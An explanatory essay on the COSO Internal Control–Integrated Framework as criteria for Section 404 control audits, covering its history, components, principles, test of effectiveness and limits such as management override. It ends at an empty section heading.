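# The COSO Internal Control–Integrated Framework as Criteria for Control Audits

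## What audit criteria are, and where the COSO framework came from

The *Internal Control–Integrated Framework* is a set of written criteria for judging whether an organization's internal controls work. These controls are the approvals, comparisons, reviews and restrictions that keep an organization's records accurate and its staff within their authority. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private group of five American accounting and finance bodies, published the framework in 1992 and revised it in 2013. Nearly every company that must report on its financial controls to American investors uses it, and so do the audit firms that check those reports.

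### What an attestation consists of

An attestation is an independent practitioner's report on whether something another party is responsible for meets stated criteria. The most familiar example is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. Management, the responsible party, prepares the financial statements, which are the subject matter. The criteria are accounting rules, called generally accepted accounting principles in the United States. An audit firm, the practitioner, compares the statements with those rules and gives an opinion for shareholders and lenders who cannot inspect the books themselves. An outside audit of an AI developer's safety procedures would need the same parts.

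Readers seldom look at the criteria, but an audit opinion means little without them. If an auditor calls something "satisfactory" without naming a standard, the reader learns only what that auditor thought, and another auditor could disagree without either being wrong. Accounting rules largely prevent this by specifying, for example, when a sale counts as revenue and how to value unsold stock. An auditor and a finance director may still disagree about how a rule applies, but they are working from the same rule.

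For most of the twentieth century auditors had no such text for controls, partly because of what they wanted to know about them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, traced the history in *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003). Auditors had once checked transactions in detail. As they moved to testing samples, they began to look at a company's controls to decide how large the samples should be. They could test less where a control was well designed and in use. Since this judgment served the auditor's own planning and no outsider read it, there was little need for a public standard.

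In 1949 the accountants' professional institute defined internal control as, roughly, all the methods a business uses to safeguard its assets, check its accounting data, promote efficiency and encourage staff to follow policy. In 1977, after investigations found widespread illegal or questionable corporate payments, Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. It required companies to keep accounting controls "sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that, among other things, transactions have management's authorization and someone compares the recorded assets with the actual ones at reasonable intervals. The act specified what controls had to achieve, but gave no method for deciding whether a particular set of controls was sufficient.

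The difference between a definition and a criterion came up again when the SEC wrote its 2003 rule. The SEC had proposed to borrow its definition of control from an existing auditing standard, and 14 of the 25 parties who commented on that definition opposed it. Several of them, including the audit firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and committees of the American Bar Association, objected that the standard gave managers no measure for determining whether controls were effective. The bar association's committees doubted that the rule could work without one. The objection had merit, because a definition only identifies what to assess, and an assessor also needs a way to decide whether controls are good enough.

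### Internal control, ICFR and material weakness

COSO's 1992 definition, which the 2013 revision keeps, describes internal control as a process that a board, managers and other staff carry out to gain reasonable assurance that the organization will meet its objectives. "Reasonable" means a high level of confidence, short of certainty. The objectives fall into three groups: effective and efficient operations, reliable financial reporting, and compliance with the law. The definition is broad enough to include a hospital's double check of drug doses and a bank's screening of new customers.

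Internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is the part of a company's internal control that affects whether its published financial statements are reliable. Examples are a rule that the employee who orders goods may not also approve the payment, and a monthly comparison of the company's cash records with the bank's.

A material weakness is a deficiency in ICFR serious enough that a material misstatement, meaning an error big enough to matter to an investor, could go uncaught. A company can have one even if this year's figures are correct, for example if it earns much of its revenue abroad and nobody reviews the conversion of foreign sales into dollars. If a company has even one material weakness, its ICFR cannot be judged "effective".

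The opinion on the accounts and the opinion on the controls can therefore differ. In *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Cunningham (2025) stressed that a company with ineffective controls can receive a clean opinion on its financial statements. An auditor who cannot rely on the controls can test more of the transactions directly. A company with effective controls can also publish materially wrong statements. Cunningham, a critic of the current rules, takes this as a reason to give control audits less weight. It is at least a reason not to treat one opinion as a substitute for the other.

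### The Treadway Commission and the 1992 framework

The missing standard arose more from fraud than from theoretical interest in controls. In the 1970s, after a series of corporate reporting failures, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) paid for the Cohen Commission to study auditors' responsibilities. In 1977 the commission proposed that auditors examine accounting controls more broadly and form a conclusion on whether the controls worked. Little came of the proposal, according to *COSO ― Is “it” fit for purpose?*, a hostile history of COSO from around 2006.

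In 1985 the AICPA and four other bodies sponsored a new inquiry. The other four were the American Accounting Association (whose members are mostly academics), the Financial Executives Institute, the Institute of Internal Auditors and the National Association of Accountants (now the Institute of Management Accountants). Its formal name was the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting (1987), but most people call it the Treadway Commission after its chairman, James C. Treadway Jr., a former SEC commissioner. Its six members worked independently of the sponsors from October 1985 to September 1987 to find what leads to fraudulent financial reporting and how to reduce it.

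The commissioners tried to measure how common such fraud was but gave up because they could not count undetected cases. They concluded that reliable reporting begins with a company's top management and that outside auditors have a "crucial, but secondary role". Earlier reforms were limited because they had concentrated on the auditor.

This view made a company's own controls more important. The commission recommended that the SEC require every public company to publish a signed management report assessing the effectiveness of its controls. But accountants, internal auditors and executives each meant something different by internal control, which would have made it hard for managers to sign such a report and for readers to compare reports from different companies. The commission therefore also asked its sponsors to bring the competing concepts and definitions together and develop what the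 SEC later called "a common reference point".

The sponsors' committee, COSO, took this on. According to Financial Executive's *Integrating concepts internal control*, in 1989 it gave the study to the Financial Executives Research Foundation, which hired the audit firm Coopers & Lybrand to carry it out. Coopers & Lybrand was then one of the eight largest accounting firms and is now part of PricewaterhouseCoopers. An advisory council of corporate executives, auditors and academics oversaw the work. The new criteria were thus written by members of the profession that would later earn fees by applying them, which critics have continued to point out.

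COSO put a draft out for three months of public comment, with an executive briefing dated March 12, 1991. The draft divided internal control into nine components:

- integrity, ethical values and competence
- the control environment
- establishing objectives
- risk assessment
- information systems
- control procedures
- communication
- managing change
- monitoring

The final version, COSO's *Internal control, integrated framework* (1992), came out in September 1992 with five components: control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. COSO reduced the number mostly by merging components from the draft. For example, it combined information systems with communication and moved integrity into the control environment. It removed objectives from internal control altogether, agreeing with some respondents that choosing objectives is part of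 managing a business, not controlling it. COSO treated objectives as a precondition of control instead.

*COSO ― Is "it" fit for purpose?* blames the cuts on lobbying by an "old guard" of auditors but gives no evidence. It also calls COSO inconsistent, because COSO's 2006 guidance for smaller companies again stressed that a company must first have suitable objectives. That complaint seems overstated, because objectives can be necessary for control without being part of it. Because of the cuts, an assessor who uses the framework takes the organization's objectives as given and asks whether its controls give reasonable assurance of meeting them, leaving others to judge whether the objectives are the right ones. This does little harm in financial reporting, where accounting rules and securities law already set most of the objectives.

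The General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress, criticized the framework almost immediately in *Comments on Treadway Commission's Report on Internal Controls* (October 1992). It objected that COSO had not advocated public reporting on financial controls, which the Treadway Commission had wanted. It also said that COSO had left the safeguarding of assets out of the controls over financial reporting and had failed to recognize how much an external auditor could contribute to evaluating controls. COSO addressed the safeguarding of assets in an addendum two years later.

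Auditors accepted the framework sooner than companies did. The AICPA wrote COSO's definition of internal control into its auditing standards in 1995. Parveen Gupta's survey for the Institute of Management Accountants found only modest use among companies before 2002. Of 373 managers and internal auditors, 37.8% said their company had not used the framework at all to manage its risks and controls, and 11.3% said their company had used it to a large extent.

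### Who must comply with Section 404

Congress changed the law after Enron and other large companies collapsed in accounting scandals. Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes management responsible for maintaining adequate ICFR and requires it to assess, in each annual report, whether ICFR was effective at the end of the financial year. The SEC's 2003 rule also requires management to name the framework it used, which must pass the SEC's four tests of suitability. Section 404(b) requires the same firm that audits the company's financial statements to attest to management's assessment.

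In attestation terms, management is the responsible party, internal control over financial reporting at year-end is the subject matter, and the COSO framework supplies the criteria. The audit firm is the practitioner, and investors are the readers.

Management's part applies to almost every company that files annual reports with the SEC, with the main exceptions being registered investment companies and issuers of asset-backed securities. The auditor's part applies to far fewer companies because Congress and the SEC have narrowed it three times, mostly on the ground that its costs burden small companies most. The exemptions depend largely on public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted "non-accelerated filers", which were then companies with a float below $75 million. In 2012 it exempted "emerging growth companies", a status that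 lasts at most about five years after a company first sells shares to the public and ends sooner if the company grows too large. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with annual revenue under $100 million and a float under $700 million.

More than half of reporting companies are now exempt from Section 404(b). Cunningham cites 6,205 management assessments and 3,142 auditor attestations for 2020.

The SEC wants to go much further. In June 2025 a House subcommittee considered a draft bill that would have made the SEC revise its thresholds. In May 2026 the SEC proposed its own plan, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), which would keep the auditor attestation requirement only for companies that have had a public float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and have been reporting for at least five years. The table shows the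 effect on companies subject to Section 404.

| Company | Management's assessment | Auditor's attestation today | Auditor's attestation under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Float of $2 billion or more, reporting for at least five years | Required | Required | Required |
| Float of $2 billion or more, reporting for one to five years | Required | Required | Exempt |
| Float of $700 million to $2 billion, reporting for at least one year | Required | Required | Exempt |
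| Float of $75 million to $700 million and revenue of $100 million or more, reporting for at least one year | Required | Required, unless an emerging growth company | Exempt |
| Float under $75 million, or float under $700 million with revenue under $100 million | Required | Exempt | Exempt |

Umesh (2026) reports in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* that the SEC's proposal would exempt about 1,700 more companies, 27% of all public companies, from the auditor's part, and that accounting firms could lose more than $400 million in fees. Even a newly listed company worth over $1 trillion would be exempt for its first five years. As of September 2026, the commission had not yet approved the proposal, so the existing thresholds still applied.

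The SEC acknowledges that the attestation makes management's own report more reliable and may reveal a material weakness that management missed or played down. But it argues that the savings justify the loss for companies below the new threshold, and that lighter rules will persuade more companies to go public and stay public. It adds that the companies still covered would hold 93.5% of the total public float. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC about the proposal, objects that going without an attestation would become the permanent default for about 81% of domestic registrants, whereas Congress designed the exemption for emerging growth companies as a temporary on-ramp. Georgiev also doubts that Congress gave the SEC authority for so large a change.

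Both counts are right, but they measure different things. Most of the money in the stock market would stay in companies with audited controls, but that would be little help to people whose savings are in the others. The COSO framework would still matter at exempt companies because management's yearly assessment and the ordinary audit of the accounts would continue, as Cooley's *SEC proposes simplified filer status rules and expanded disclosure accommodations* (2026) points out. But at roughly four companies in five, only the managers responsible for the controls would report publicly on whether those controls met the criteria.

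## What the framework requires: five components, seventeen principles and the test of effectiveness

Managers who sign a Section 404 assessment compare their company's controls with COSO's five components and, since 2013, with the seventeen principles that explain them. Auditors who attest to the assessment use the same framework. COSO lets management choose the controls instead of listing ones that every company must have, because the right control depends on a company's business, its technology, the skills of its staff and the laws that apply to it.

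### The five components

The control environment is the setting in which everyone in the organization works. It includes the conduct of directors and senior managers, the division of authority, the people the company hires and the behavior it rewards. A common control is a code of conduct that employees sign when they join and again every year, but signatures alone prove little. In *Challenges and leading practices related to implementing COSO's "Internal Control — Integrated Framework"*, Burns and Herrygers (2014), of the audit firm Deloitte, recall that many people considered Enron's code world-class at the time of its fraud. In companies with material frauds, they write, pressure on earnings often outweighs the official message about integrity.

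Risk assessment means working out what could stop the organization from meeting its objectives, and how serious each threat is. One control is a yearly meeting where the heads of finance and sales list the ways someone could falsify the accounts, such as recording January's sales in December. The audit committee, the group of directors who oversee financial reporting, then challenges the list. Burns and Herrygers warn that managers may concentrate on stolen stock and padded expense claims and overlook false reporting. The two put stock theft and padded claims at only 3 to 4 percent of the material frauds that come to light. An assessment also goes out of date when a company takes on new risks, for example by buying a competitor or replacing its accounting software.

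Control activities are the checks most people think of as controls. In one of COSO's examples, a maker of sporting goods uses software to compare each supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. If the price or quantity differs by more than a set amount, the software blocks the invoice and the payables manager investigates. This control is preventive because it acts before the company has processed a wrong invoice. A detective control, as COSO defines it, finds the error later, but before the company has finished the larger task, such as issuing its financial reports.

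COSO also expects management to consider how precise a control is. A purchasing manager who reviews every purchase over $1 million limits the size of any error but misses errors in smaller purchases. An automatic comparison of every order with the price list covers purchases of all sizes. Management also has to consider the segregation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person controls all of it. An employee who can authorize a credit sale, record it and handle the cash can invent a sale without anyone noticing. A small company may not have enough staff to divide the work this way, so COSO lets it use a substitute, such as a regular check by someone outside the sales team.

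Information and communication covers what people need to know to operate the controls, and how they pass it on. A hotline to the audit committee is one such control. A clerk whose manager tells her to backdate a sale can report it without going through that manager, and outside parties such as suppliers can use a similar line. This component also covers the quality of data. A manager who compares spending with the budget every month will miss overspending at a subsidiary if the spending report leaves it out.

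Monitoring is how an organization checks all of its controls. Internal auditors might sample bank reconciliations each quarter to see whether staff did them properly. COSO separates monitoring from control activities by purpose. A monthly check that finds and corrects missing entries is a control activity, while finding out why entries keep going missing and making a manager responsible for fixing the cause is monitoring. The distinction is not always clear, and COSO accepts that a supervisor's review may be either.

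### Three categories of objective

Whether a control is effective depends on whether it serves an operations, reporting or compliance objective. Operations objectives include protecting assets and running the business efficiently. COSO gives the example of servicing equipment after every 500 hours of use.

The 2013 revision widened the reporting category, which in 1992 covered published financial statements. The category now includes financial and non-financial reports for readers inside or outside the organization, such as a sustainability report or a weekly count of factory defects that only managers see.

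COSO draws the relationship between objectives and components as a cube. The three categories of objective are the columns and the five components are the rows. The third dimension is the organization's structure, from the whole company down to a single unit. For example, a legally required inspection of storage tanks at one chemical plant belongs in the control activities row and the compliance column, at the level of that plant.

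An assessor may limit the conclusion to one category of objective, as the 1992 text already allowed, or to one part of the organization. The assessment must still cover all five components, and COSO applies all seventeen principles to each category. A drug company could therefore have effective control over its accounts but ineffective control over the safety of its trials. A Section 404 assessment would cover only its control over the accounts.

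A deficiency that is serious for one division may matter little to the company as a whole, so COSO tells management to evaluate it again at the level being reported on.

### What changed in 2013

The 1992 text explained each component at length but left assessors to infer what each one required. COSO says the principles were implicit in that text. Before the revision, COSO surveyed users and received more than 750 responses, a large majority of which favored updating the framework without overhauling it (COSO, 2013). PricewaterhouseCoopers wrote the new edition. When COSO hired the firm's predecessor, Coopers & Lybrand, to write the original, it gave that firm the right of first refusal on future updates.

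The new edition kept the same five components and listed seventeen principles under them. COSO's 2006 guidance for smaller companies had listed twenty. The table gives the seventeen principles in short form, and its last column shows how many "points of focus", or typical characteristics, accompany each one. The counts come from *The Updated COSO Internal Control Framework*, a guide by the consulting firm Protiviti.

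| Component | Principle: the organization... | Points of focus |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | 1. shows commitment to integrity and ethical values | 4 |
| | 2. has a board that is independent of management and oversees internal control | 5 |
| | 3. sets up structures, reporting lines and authority | 3 |
| | 4. attracts, develops and keeps competent people | 4 |
| | 5. holds people accountable for their control duties | 5 |
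| Risk assessment | 6. states its objectives clearly enough to identify the risks to them | 5 |
| | 7. identifies and analyzes those risks | 5 |
| | 8. considers the potential for fraud | 4 |
| | 9. identifies and assesses significant changes | 3 |
| Control activities | 10. chooses control activities that reduce risks to acceptable levels | 6 |
| | 11. chooses general controls over technology | 4 |
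| | 12. puts controls into practice through policies and procedures | 6 |
| Information and communication | 13. obtains and uses relevant, good-quality information | 5 |
| | 14. communicates internally about control | 4 |
| | 15. communicates with outside parties about control | 5 |
| Monitoring | 16. evaluates whether the components are working | 7 |
| | 17. reports deficiencies promptly to those who can correct them | 4 |

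Some commenters on the drafts thought seventeen principles were too many. They wanted to merge fraud (Principle 8) with the general analysis of risks, and technology controls (Principle 11) with the general choice of control activities. COSO kept both separate because it considered each important in its own right. The separation matters in practice because, under the 2013 test, the failure of one principle makes a company's controls ineffective. A company that neglects fraud therefore fails the test even if its analysis of other risks is excellent.

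William Schneider, an accounting director at AT&T who advised on the revision, told the Journal of Accountancy that an explicit list of principles would remove a source of contention between auditors and the companies they audit. Whether or not it did, the list established which subjects they had to discuss.

The points of focus caused more trouble. Principle 1, on integrity, has four:

- Directors and managers set the tone by their own behavior.
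- The company has standards of conduct.
- It evaluates whether people follow them.
- It deals with departures from them promptly and consistently.

The first public draft called such items "attributes" and presumed that a company would have them in place. According to COSO, some respondents feared that managers, auditors and regulators would turn the attributes into a checklist, while others asked whether they were requirements. COSO returned to the 1992 term, "points of focus", and removed the presumption.

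Management may now decide that some points of focus do not suit the company, and it may add others. COSO does not require a separate assessment of each point. In Protiviti's illustration, a company satisfies Principle 1 with three of the four points above, although it has never formally written down its standards of conduct. Protiviti still thought that someone, perhaps the external auditors, might end up using a checklist.

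The concession made the framework more flexible but somewhat less precise. Its most specific statements are optional, and the required ones are broad enough to fit a bank, a brewery or a government department.

COSO released the revision on May 14, 2013, and said it would treat the 1992 text as superseded after December 15, 2014. Until then, a company could use either version but was supposed to disclose which. A company whose financial year ended in December could use the old text for 2013 and was expected to use the new one for 2014. Most did, but in September 2014 Burns and Herrygers reported that some companies, after consulting their boards and auditors, had decided to keep the 1992 text for another year. The auditor had to follow the company's choice because auditing standards require both to use the same framework.

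COSO did not expect the change to alter what managers asserted about their controls under Section 404. But it advised them to check whether their existing controls covered all seventeen principles, because some systems might not show this clearly.

### The test of effectiveness

Internal control is effective, in COSO's terms, if it reduces the risk of missing an objective to an acceptable level. To reach that conclusion, management has to make a series of decisions:

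1. It decides which principles are relevant. COSO presumes that all seventeen are. In a rare case management may set one aside, but it has to explain how the component could work without it.
2. It decides whether each relevant principle is *present*, meaning that the principle exists in the design of the controls and that the company has put this design in place.
3. It decides whether each relevant principle is *functioning*, meaning that the principle continues to exist in the way people actually run the controls.
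4. It makes the same two decisions about each component. A component cannot pass if one of its relevant principles has failed.
5. It decides whether the five components are *operating together*, so that in combination they bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

Management needs "persuasive evidence" for its decisions, but COSO prescribes no particular process for gathering it. COSO also allows management to weigh a control's cost against its benefit, and a principle can be present and functioning even if the company has not tried to reach the highest standard.

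Most assessments find internal control deficiencies, which are shortcomings that make the organization less likely to achieve its objectives. A principle can pass despite having several. A major deficiency is a deficiency, or combination of deficiencies, that severely reduces the likelihood of achieving those objectives. If a principle has a major deficiency, both the principle and its component fail, and management cannot call the system effective, however strong the other sixteen principles are.

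This is less strict than it sounds, because management may count a control toward one principle even if it set up the control to serve another. Suppose a company has no formal assessment of fraud risk, which puts Principle 8 in doubt. If it has made named managers responsible for preventing fraud under Principle 3, and disciplines those who neglect that duty under Principle 5, management may conclude from those controls that the company does consider fraud, and so that Principle 8 is met. In a real assessment, this argument may be hard to distinguish from the claim that meeting the other principles excuses a failure of Principle 8, which it does not.

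COSO published a hypothetical assessment of a control environment that shows how it expects management to judge severity. The company had no formal training in its standards of conduct, no process for evaluating employees against them and only improvised ways of dealing with violations. Management classed the combination as major, so Principle 1 failed. The board had not formally documented its review of risk assessments, but management considered this minor or thought other controls compensated for it, so Principle 2 passed. The company's oversight had not kept up with changes in the business, but the changes affected only a small part of it, so Principle 3 also passed. Principle 5 failed because senior managers received large bonuses tied directly to sales, and there was no sign that anyone had considered the pressure this might create. The component failed because two of its five principles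 failed, though a single failure would have had the same result.

Small deficiencies can also add up to a major one. In another of COSO's scenarios, a manufacturer with very low tolerance for defects introduces new technology without training its staff properly. This leads to deficiencies under four principles, covering competence (4), responding to change (9), carrying out procedures (12) and evaluating controls (16). Management at first finds each deficiency tolerable and passes all five components. When it considers the deficiencies together, it sees that poor training caused all four and threatens the quality the customer has specified. It reclassifies the lack of training as a major deficiency, so the system is no longer effective. The fifth decision in the list is meant to catch such problems, which an assessor would miss by taking the components one at a time.

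COSO's definitions are partly circular. A principle fails if it has a major deficiency, but COSO also says a major deficiency exists when management finds that a component and at least one of its principles have failed. The only independent criterion is that the deficiency *severely* reduces the likelihood of achieving objectives, and COSO does not quantify "severely".

COSO tells companies under Section 404 to classify deficiencies using only the SEC's categories, and a material weakness then rules out effective control under the framework as well. Burns and Herrygers add that if one of the seventeen principles is not present and functioning, the company has a major deficiency, which equates to a material weakness. This is harder to apply to principles that are only indirectly connected to the accounts. An assessor can estimate how large an error might get through a faulty invoice check,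 but Burns and Herrygers acknowledge that a poor ethics program is much harder to quantify, so the judgment has to be more qualitative.

### An example: late reviews of journal entries

Most entries in a company's general ledger, its main accounting record, come from software that processes invoices and payments. An employee types in a manual journal entry directly, for instance to record an estimate of a bill that has not yet arrived. Manual entries bypass many of the usual checks, so they are a convenient way to inflate profits and a common source of honest mistakes. In one of COSO's examples, a company has different people initiate, approve and record these entries, and has a senior employee review the supporting documents.

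Suppose a company's policy requires someone other than the preparer to review and sign every manual entry before the books close, which is when the company stops recording entries for the month. An assessor samples 40 entries from the year and finds that the reviewer signed all of them, but signed 12 after the books had closed.

The late signatures are most relevant to Principle 12, which concerns putting policies into practice. Depending on why they were late, they may also raise doubts about other principles.

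| Principle | Present? | Functioning? |
|---|---|---|
| 10. Choice of control activities | Yes. Management saw the risk of false or mistaken entries and chose an independent review to reduce it. | Uncertain. In 12 cases the review came too late to stop a bad entry before the close. |
| 12. Policies and procedures | Yes, if the policy makes someone responsible for the review and sets a deadline. | Doubtful. The reviewer missed the deadline for 30% of the sample. |
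| 5. Accountability | Yes, if a manager is responsible for enforcing the deadline. | Doubtful, if nobody acted on the late reviews. |
| 16. Evaluation of controls | Yes, if the company has a routine for checking that reviews take place. | Doubtful, if nobody noticed the problem until the assessor took a sample. |

The "present" half of the test is easier to judge. The company has a sensible policy, it has appointed a reviewer, and the signatures show that the arrangement exists in practice. The answer would be less clear if the policy required a review but set no deadline. COSO expects procedures to include the timing of a control, so a review with no deadline has a gap in its design even if the reviewer works promptly. In one of COSO's examples, a college removes departing employees' access to its ledger, and the human resources department follows up if it has no confirmation within 24 hours.

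COSO does not require a company to use the strongest control available. Software that holds every manual entry until the reviewer approves it would have been a stronger control, because it would have made late reviews impossible, but its absence does not by itself mean that Principle 10 fails.

Whether Principle 12 is "functioning" is harder to judge. The reviewer met the deadline 28 times out of 40. COSO's points of focus under Principle 12 include performing controls on time, as defined by the company's own policies, and by that measure the control failed 12 times. But points of focus are optional, and Principle 12 covers all of the company's control activities, not just this review, so the assessor still has to decide how much the 12 failures matter.

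Much depends on when the reviewer signed. A company usually publishes its results some weeks after the books close, so if the reviewer signed two days late, the company could still have corrected an error before publication. The review would then have worked as a detective control, though it had failed as a preventive one. A review signed after publication did not protect anyone who relied on the published figures. The dates may also show that the reviewer signed all 12 entries in one afternoon, shortly before the assessor arrived. COSO considers a procedure useless if someone performs it by rote, without attention to the risk, so this pattern would cast doubt on the 28 punctual signatures too.

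Section 404 concerns the state of controls at the end of the financial year, so the timing of failures matters. Twelve late reviews in the spring, followed by a new reviewer and no late reviews from July, are less worrying than twelve in the last quarter.

Management may also point to other controls that would have caught a bad entry. For example, it might compare each month's results with the budget and investigate any difference above $5 million. That helps only if the comparison is precise enough to catch a material error. If an error of $3 million would be material, a false entry of that size could pass both the late review and the budget comparison. An independent reconciliation of the same accounts before publication would be better evidence.

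Finally, the assessor has to judge severity by the SEC's standard, which is whether a material misstatement could have gone uncaught. The share of late reviews is not enough to judge this, because one late review of an entry that added a large sum to December's revenue may create far more risk than twelve late reviews of entries that moved small sums between travel budgets. The fact that all 40 entries turned out to be correct also doesn't show that the controls would have caught a material misstatement.

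An assessor could reasonably record a deficiency and still call the company's controls effective if the late entries were small, the reviewer had read them before publication, and a reconciliation covered the same accounts. But if the late entries included the largest of the year, no other control was precise enough to catch an error in them, and nobody had noticed the delays, Principle 12 would not be functioning. The control activities component would then fail, and the company would have to report a material weakness.

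Many real cases fall between these two. The assessor might find that the late entries were of moderate size, that other controls would probably have caught most errors, and that the reviewer was late because the finance department was short of staff. The assessor should then also look for late bank reconciliations and hurried estimates elsewhere, since several tolerable deficiencies with the same cause can together amount to a major deficiency. COSO sets no number of late reviews at which a principle stops functioning. It requires management to judge how severe deficiencies are and whether principles are present and functioning.

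## What the word "effective" promises: reasonable assurance and the limits of control

An assessor can find twelve late reviews and still call a company's controls effective, because "effective" means only that the controls provide *reasonable assurance*, not a guarantee that nothing will go wrong. COSO, Congress and the audit regulator each define reasonable assurance slightly differently.

### How much assurance is reasonable

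COSO defines reasonable assurance mostly by what it does not mean. In the glossary to its September 2012 draft of the revised framework, COSO explained that internal control, however good, cannot guarantee that an organization will meet its objectives. In the final text, COSO adds that this does not imply frequent failure. Neither passage sets a minimum level of assurance. The test of effectiveness comes closest, since it requires controls to reduce risk to an "acceptable level", but COSO leaves managers and directors to judge "how much control is enough".

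The assurance COSO promises also depends on the objective. Effective control over reporting or compliance gives reasonable assurance that the company meets its objective. Where outside events may have a large effect on operations, COSO promises only that managers and directors will understand how well the company is running those operations. For example, a farm's controls cannot prevent a drought, but they can warn its owners early that the harvest is failing.

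Congress used the phrase "reasonable assurances" in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 and defined it in a 1988 amendment as the degree of assurance that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own ...". The test is what a careful person would want, because a reckless chief executive might be content with very little control. It is still imprecise. The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) calls reasonableness an objective standard but accepts that companies may make a range of judgments about it. The congressional committee that settled the 1988 wording had likewise expected companies to weigh several factors, including the cost of compliance.

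The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created to regulate auditors, comes closest to stating a probability. *AS 1000* (2024), its standard on auditors' general responsibilities, describes reasonable assurance as high but not absolute. The board's first standard for control audits, which appears in the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), was more specific. Under that standard, reasonable assurance left a "remote likelihood," meaning a slight chance, that controls would miss a material misstatement.

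In 2007 the PCAOB replaced that standard with *AS 2201* (2007), which keeps the same threshold in its definition of a material weakness. A material weakness requires a "reasonable" possibility, meaning more than remote, that a material misstatement will go uncaught. The PCAOB lets auditors judge this possibility without assigning it a percentage.

The SEC's staff treat the definitions as equivalent. Their *Staff Statement on Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* calls reasonable assurance a high level of assurance and traces it to the prudent-officials test. This is about right for financial reporting. The PCAOB also has auditors apply that test to deficiencies, though it can only make a finding more serious. If a deficiency might leave prudent officials without reasonable assurance, the auditor should treat it as an indicator of a material weakness. For objectives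 without such a regulator, a company has only COSO's "acceptable level", which may be lower than a prudent outsider would want.

Management's controls give assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, while the control audit gives assurance that the controls have no material weakness. A clean opinion on controls therefore lets an investor be highly confident that the controls are effective. On its own, it justifies somewhat less confidence in the accounts, because even effective controls can miss a material misstatement. This is one reason the same firm also audits the accounts.

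### The limits COSO names

COSO lists six limits that can make even an effective system fail: unsuitable objectives, faulty judgment, human error, management override, collusion and outside events.

A company with good controls may efficiently pursue a bad objective. COSO warns that a company with a weak process for setting objectives will struggle to notice when those objectives are vague or unrealistic. Outside events, such as a flood or the bankruptcy of a large customer, can prevent a company from meeting its operating goals however good its controls are. Such events are a weaker excuse for false accounts, because a company that loses its largest customer can still report the loss correctly.

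Honest people also make mistakes. Managers make decisions under commercial pressure with the time and information they have, and some of those decisions turn out badly. Employees may perform a sound control poorly. In COSO's examples, a supervisor forgets to investigate an exception, and a temporary worker covering for a sick colleague does a check incorrectly.

The PCAOB does not require a control to work every time to be effective. Fully automated controls are generally free of such lapses. An auditor who has tested one may rely on it in later years without repeating the test, as long as the program has not changed and the company's controls over access and program changes still work.

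Management override, as COSO uses the term, occurs when a manager deliberately overrules policies or procedures for an illegitimate purpose, either personal gain or making the company's results or compliance look better than they are. A sales director might issue false invoices to earn a bonus, or a chief executive might inflate profits before selling the company.

COSO distinguishes override from management *intervention*, in which a manager departs from a control for a legitimate reason, such as an unusual transaction the procedures did not anticipate. Managers usually intervene openly and document what they did, but they usually conceal an override. An assessor who finds that a director bypassed an approval can therefore start by looking for a record of the reason, though a dishonest director can falsify that record.

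Collusion defeats the segregation of duties. If one employee orders goods and another approves the payment, neither can pay a fictitious supplier alone, but they can do it together. An employee may also collude with a real supplier or a customer.

### Two checks and one executive

Companies often guard against honest error by checking the same thing twice. Suppose two employees separately check each accounting entry and each misses 1 error in 20. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss the same error 1 time in 400 (1/20 × 1/20). Of 2,000 errors in a year, 100 get past the first employee and 5 get past both.

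This works only if the checks are independent. If the second employee signs whatever the first has signed, all 100 errors still get through. An executive who can order both employees to pass an entry can bypass both checks, and could bypass a third just as easily. Suppose an executive does this for 1 false entry in 100 and the checks work normally on the rest. With two checks, the share of false entries that gets through is 1/100 + (99/100 × 1/400), or about 1 in 80.

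| Number of checks | Share missed without override | Share missed if an executive overrides 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 20 | About 1 in 17 |
| Two | 1 in 400 | About 1 in 80 |
| Three | 1 in 8,000 | About 1 in 99 |

The share missed cannot fall below 1 in 100, however many checks of this kind the company adds. The calculation also counts every entry equally, although an executive who overrides a control probably does so for a large amount.

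To reduce the risk that executives override controls, a company needs some controls that they cannot simply switch off. The PCAOB tells auditors to evaluate whether a company's controls address this risk. Its examples include controls over late or unusual journal entries, significant estimates, transactions with related parties (such as a director's own business) and incentives to falsify results. At a small company, where senior managers perform many of the controls themselves, the audit committee may need to oversee reporting in more detail. Title 15 of the U.S. Code also deters override by prohibiting anyone from knowingly circumventing a company's accounting controls or falsifying its records.

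These safeguards depend on people too. In 2024 the SEC brought fraud charges against the chief executive, the finance chief and the audit committee chair of Kubient, an advertising technology company. Kubient had reported $1.3 million in revenue for analyzing customers' data with its fraud-detection software. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Key Takeaways from SEC Fraud Charges Against the CEO, CFO, and Audit Committee Chair of Kubient* (2024), the customers never supplied the data. When the finance chief asked for reports to support the revenue, the chief executive made them up. Asking for evidence is a sensible control, but it could not work while the chief executive supplied the evidence.

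### What another check is worth

Cost limits control even when everyone is honest. In the example of 2,000 errors, the first check catches 1,900, the second 95 and the third fewer than 5, although each may cost about the same in wages. At some point a company spends more on finding an error than the error would have cost. COSO accepts this reasoning and, in its 2013 summary, describes the framework as a chance to drop controls that "provide minimal value in reducing risks".

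But the managers who weigh the cost of a control may not bear the losses it would prevent. Investors lose much of the money when accounts are false, so managers may settle for less control than investors would choose. Managers also have a personal interest in the decision when a control would restrain them. For financial reporting, the SEC's rule on material weaknesses sets a minimum that applies however expensive the remedy is.

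### A case of override behind signed assurances

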